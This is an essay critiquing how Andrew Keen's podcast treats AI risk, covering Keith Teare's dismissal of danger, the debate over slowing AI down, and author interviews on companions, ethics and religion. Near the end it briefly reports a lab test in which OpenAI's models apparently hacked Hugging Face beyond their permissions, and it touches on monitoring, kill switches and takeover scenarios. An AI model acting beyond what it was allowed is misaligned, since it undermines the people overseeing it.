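Much of Keen On's discussion of AI is business news, as in *Adulting*, episode 2884, from late April 2026. In an editorial, Teare argued that the AI industry had begun to act like adults. OpenAI had released ChatGPT 5.5 and turned Codex, once a tool for programmers, into the main way of using all its models. Early in the week, Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, made things up and timed out, and the company took features away from paying customers, then restored them within a day. On Friday, though, Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, and Amazon added $5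 billion. Teare saw two camps forming, one around OpenAI and Nvidia and the other around Anthropic, Google and Amazon.

That week they discussed AI's risks to jobs and equality. Teare had read an article arguing that the jobs most likely to last are those in which the human is the product, such as nursing, teaching and live performance. He added that people who lose their work also lose the company of colleagues, so religion might make a comeback. They also discussed an interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that in his best case AI makes everyone much better off but widens inequality. Teare proposed an idea from a Robert Heinlein novel, which was to pay everyone a monthly dividend from the surplus of the automated economy. Keen comments dryly that "even optimism, in Silicon Valley, ends in more inequality", but he records no objection to any of these views.

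A week earlier, in episode 2877, *Just Say It Out Loud*, they had talked directly about whether AI is dangerous. On the episode's page, Keen says Teare believes the only danger is the belief in danger itself. Teare was annoyed by an *Economist* video about the five men running AI, because he thought judging the industry by its bosses was like judging a film by the lead actor's personality. He then argued that AI isn't dangerous at all, even in the wrong hands.

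He devoted most of his argument to why people think otherwise. He said that controversy sells subscriptions and that Americans are gloomy enough about the economy to believe bad news. He cited Stanford's AI Index, which reports that Americans trust AI less than anyone else, and attributed the higher trust among people in China to economic progress there. He dismissed the warnings of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as a sales pitch meant to persuade the government that AI is so dangerous that it should back Anthropic and let nobody else control the technology.

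None of this is evidence that AI is safe. Surveys of trust measure opinion, and a person with a motive to warn of a risk, or an investor with a motive to dismiss it, may still be right. Teare also praised Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for acknowledging the risks and explaining what he was doing about them, which is odd given that Teare says there are none. He also expected AI to leave two to five companies with most of the money and power. He evidently doesn't count that as a danger, although he called how society benefits the most important question of the era.

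"I'm certainly not so sure," Keen wrote, and he compared Teare's creed to a lesson in a "Silicon Valley seminary" and a hymn for a Methodist choir. The mockery is fair, but it doesn't identify a flaw in Teare's argument. Keen's summary also doesn't include a reply from Teare, so readers would have to listen to the episode to learn how far Keen pressed him.

Keen has more to say when the argument is about politics. Earlier in 2026, Amodei had refused to let the US Department of War use Anthropic's best technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In *Is Anthropic Wrong?*, Teare argued that a company selling to governments can't dictate how they use its product. Keen was more sympathetic, and in March he suggested that Amodei might be the century's first real leader.

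Teare replied that Amodei was naive, and compared Amodei to himself in the late 1990s, when Teare's company RealNames fought Microsoft and lost. He said policy was a matter for the branches of government and the people they appoint, such as David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser. Keen answered that American politics was too dysfunctional for that, so someone like Amodei had to take an ethical stand: "If not, then who?" He hoped Amodei would use Anthropic's stock market flotation to force a public debate. This exchange is much better than the one on danger because Teare offers a democratic principle and Keen gives a reason for thinking it doesn't work in practice, so a listener can weigh the two.

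### Extinction and the calls to slow down

In *Can Keith Teare Convince Jonathan Rauch That AI Is Benign?*, a Keen On special edition from May 2026, Rauch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, joined Keen and Teare to ask why Teare was almost alone in thinking AI benign. This episode was the closest match in a partial search of Keen's Substack and podcast listings for guests who argue that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The search found no such guest, but there may well be one among more than 3,000 episodes, and the search didn't cover the slowdown debate in October and November 2026.

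He raised five dangers: lost jobs, political upheaval, harm to mental health and thinking, malicious users, and an AI that becomes conscious, sets its own agenda and kills everyone. Teare responded to the last by describing how he thinks a language model works. He said it trains only on words, records how closely each is related to the others, and uses those statistics to produce an answer word by word. In his view, such a machine is no cleverer than a calculator and can't have a plan.

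Rauch pointed out that the brain's neurons are dumb too, yet intelligence emerges from them. Teare replied that an AI can do only what humans allow, so it can't send email unless someone gives it access.

Rauch made the best objection to Teare in any of these episodes, and Teare didn't answer it. Teare had argued that a statistical machine couldn't have goals. When Rauch showed that being made of simple parts doesn't rule out having goals, Teare argued instead that a machine with goals couldn't act on them without permission. That safeguard depends on people withholding permission, and AI companies now sell agents designed to take actions such as sending emails. Teare's description of the technology was also out of date, since developers train models on images and sound as well as words, and reward them for completing tasks.

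Teare's position had shifted in another way since April, when he held, at least in Keen's summary, that AI was safe even in the wrong hands. Now he told Rauch that "what's dangerous is what a human does with AI". This view is more sensible, but by adopting it he gave up the claim in the earlier episode's headline.

Rauch wasn't entirely reassured, but his main worry was that humans would handle the technology irresponsibly, and Teare agreed. Rauch raised the case for extinction on the show through his questions, but he didn't argue that it was likely.

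Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who regards the alarm about AI as a moral panic, joined Keen and Teare in one episode. Teare had devoted an issue of his newsletter to her analysis. Keen was less convinced, but after hearing her he conceded that her analysis "isn't entirely absurd".

Teare has long opposed slowing AI down. Keen devoted episode 1405, released well before March 2024, to "the absurdity" of trying to pause generative AI. In September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown across the leading companies and warning of an existential threat, and Trump rejected calls for greater oversight, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). Altman and Elon Musk had also come out for a slowdown. Keen and Teare discussed the issue on 13 September in an episode called "Shut Up or Shut Down?" Keen's notes on it are in the podcast listing titled *Eight Profiles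 in Cowardice*, which is named after a later episode.

Teare argued that a slowdown is incoherent. In his view, if AI can improve itself beyond human control and will produce malicious agents, the only logical response is to ban it, because with self-improvement "there's no speedometer. It's either on or off." Otherwise, he thought governments should leave AI alone. Teare believes that premise is false, and he suspected the big companies of wanting rules that would hold back their open-source competitors.

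This is Teare's strongest argument, but it works only if extra time is useless. People who want a slowdown usually want it before AI reaches the point he describes, so that researchers can develop tests and controls. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance of disaster could reasonably ask for that time without wanting a permanent ban. The conversation also covered a *New York Times* piece in which Stephen Witt set out several intermediate policies, including monitoring, a kill switch and investigations like those that follow air crashes. Teare dismissed them all because he thought none would solve the problem if it were real. PBS News had Witt on to talk about the slowdown the next day, whereas Keen's audience heard about his ideas from Teare.

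This time Keen objected. Teare said that AI would need biological or nuclear weapons to threaten humanity, and that the chain of events leading there was "fantastical". Keen replied that hijacking planes and flying them into the World Trade Center had been fantastical too. "9/11 is one airplane," said Teare. There were four, but he presumably meant that killing everyone is a far bigger task. Keen was right that strange things happen, and Teare that 9/11 was far smaller, but neither got closer to establishing how likely such a chain of events is.

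In his introduction, Keen wrote that he didn't disagree with Teare's all-or-nothing logic, but that the real world is "forever half-pregnant". He argued that the American economy now depends so heavily on AI investment that nobody will shut anything down unless there is an AI disaster comparable to 9/11 or Covid. This political prediction is plausible, but it leaves open whether a slowdown would be wise.

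### Authors and their worries

Keen's interviews with authors focus less on the AI companies, but they don't always cover the risks in more depth. Jamie Metzl, a futurist and novelist, wrote *The AI Ten Commandments* with GPT-5 over five or six thousand exchanges. He wanted to find the moral principles that all human traditions share, since the people who wrote the biblical commandments knew nothing of the Americas, Asia or most of Africa. The resulting principles include showing compassion, doing no harm, being truthful, sharing generously and living in harmony with nature.

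Keen objected that nobody needs GPT-5 for this and that people could get most of the list from a local Buddhist centre. Metzl partly agreed but argued that a world without agreed norms is more dangerous. He said that Kant described a league of peace in 1795 and that it took 150 years and two world wars to get the United Nations Charter, which would have been even harder without a stated goal. He also said that the UN has now largely failed, which weakens his example.

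He was more persuasive about an eleventh commandment, that governments must regulate technologies that could change the world. In Keen's summary, relying on the heads of AI companies, even the best of them, to do the right thing is "a terrible strategy", because some company will always see an opportunity. Nobody at the start of the nuclear age told the builders to do as they liked. The argument doesn't depend on the other ten commandments or on GPT-5, and it is a direct answer to Teare, whose episode had come out two days earlier.

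*The Friend Machine*, by the Toronto novelist Victoria Hetherington, is about a harm that has already happened. It begins with a night in 2023 when Replika, a company that makes AI companions, changed its code, and thousands of users woke to find their AI partners cold. Hetherington interviewed experts and then spent months gaining the trust of people who had married their chatbots or given them bodies and Instagram accounts. She told Keen that she felt sad after every interview because the empathy is fake "and these people are alone".

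She explains that companions designed for romance never tire, disagree or stay angry, as people do, so users gradually lose the ability to get on with people. She calls this "moral deskilling". She allowed for exceptions, such as an isolated truck driver caring for his sick mother, for whom a companion might do no net harm. She also admitted to having long talks with ChatGPT after arguments with friends, until it called her "sweetheart" and invited her to sit beside it. She wants much tighter regulation and would bar children from using the technology until they are 18.

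Hetherington gives a close account of how this harm happens. A few dozen or even a hundred interviews couldn't show how common it is, though, and people who marry chatbots are unlikely to be typical users. Keen admired her for avoiding the usual "humanist" polemic. He ended by asking whether she was a human or a bot, and she said she was "either a terrible AI" or "a somewhat okay human".

In October 2024 Keen interviewed the economic historian Robert Skidelsky about *Mindless*. In Keen's summary, Skidelsky doesn't think AI is an existential threat yet, but fears what smart machines could do to the human condition. They also discussed John Maynard Keynes's mistaken forecast about the future of work. Skidelsky had been firmer in an earlier book, where, according to The Spectator Australia's *The balance of power between humans and machines* (2023), he dismissed annihilation by a superintelligent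 computer on the grounds that science tells us we can't create one. The reviewer rightly asked, "But does it?" Keen's short notes don't show whether he asked Skidelsky the same question.

Keen is most curious about AI when the subject is religion. Sam Kestenbaum had reported for *Harper's* on Americans who use ChatGPT to summon spirits, including some at an expo in a Los Angeles airport hotel. They believe the spirits were always there and that the chatbot, which they don't consider alive, reaches them as a Ouija board does, but faster. Keen wondered whether AI offered a new religion and decided that it was probably "a digital replica of traditional faith". Two months earlier, Adam Kirsch had agreed with him that AI might be the aliens people were waiting for. According to Keen, Kirsch described AI as a kind of nonhuman mind that doesn't experience the world as people do.

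### Range and checking

These interviews are the best argument for the way Keen covers AI. A panel of engineers would probably not have brought up the truck driver or the spirits in the airport hotel, and might not have thought of Keynes. Not all the guests are gloomy. In *Keen on AI*, Poleg describes his interview about work, energy demand and the structure of society as "lively, short, and optimistic".

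Because the show covers so many subjects, it can give AI little attention even when AI is in the news. Keen released eight episodes from 10 to 17 September 2026, around the time of the calls for a slowdown. Seven covered other subjects, including the Iran war, Frederick Douglass and the wealth of small-business owners. The only one about AI was with Teare, who thinks the fear of it is baseless.

Interviewing one guest at a time also leaves Keen largely responsible for challenging factual claims about AI. He has criticized the web since 2007 and calls himself a tech naysayer, but he seldom argues about how the technology works. On 8 September, Kirsch described AI to him as a nonhuman mind. Five days later, Teare, who compares AI to a calculator, told him that there is no such thing as AI as an independent actor. These views can't both be right, and either guest would have had to defend his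 if the other had been there. The discussion of Rauch's point about neurons shows the difference a second guest can make.

Metzl's book also rests on the technical claim that GPT-5 could survey every tradition in recorded history at once. But a language model learns from the text its developers collect, which contains far more English than Quechua and nothing from traditions that nobody wrote down. Keen's recorded objection was that the commandments were banal, but he could also have asked whether they were universal.

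Keen's notes to "Shut Up or Shut Down?" include a report that Kimi, a Chinese AI model, had been sending every query to Anthropic's Claude, with the comment, apparently Teare's, that "there was actually no Kimi". But Kimi's maker publishes the model for anyone to download and run on their own machines without Claude. The model therefore exists, though some service using its name may have sent queries to Claude.

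In July, Keen's *Kill Bill or Kill Keith?* reported Teare's view that government can't keep up with AI. Teare's example was a laboratory test in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI caught, stopped and reported it faster than any regulator could have. Teare may be right about government, but two months earlier he had told Rauch that an AI can't take actions it hasn't been permitted to take, and the models in his example had apparently done so. Keen's essay doesn't mention the contradiction. He moves on to inequality, then to Michel Foucault and the book that Teare had just written with AI in under a week.

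The same essay shows how hard it can be to tell Keen's views from Teare's. Keen writes that Anthropic and OpenAI are "cynically" backing a bill for an AI kill switch in order to protect their dominance. Teare often makes that kind of charge against the big AI companies, but Keen doesn't attribute this one to him.

Keen's interviews with technical experts aren't always technical. In March 2026 he interviewed David Sussillo, a neuroscientist at Meta who had worked at Google Brain with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Sussillo was unusually well qualified to judge whether a machine made of simple parts could develop a mind of its own, but the conversation focused on his childhood because he had written a memoir about having parents addicted to heroin and growing up in a children's home. In Keen's chapter list, neural networks take up about four of the 36 minutes.
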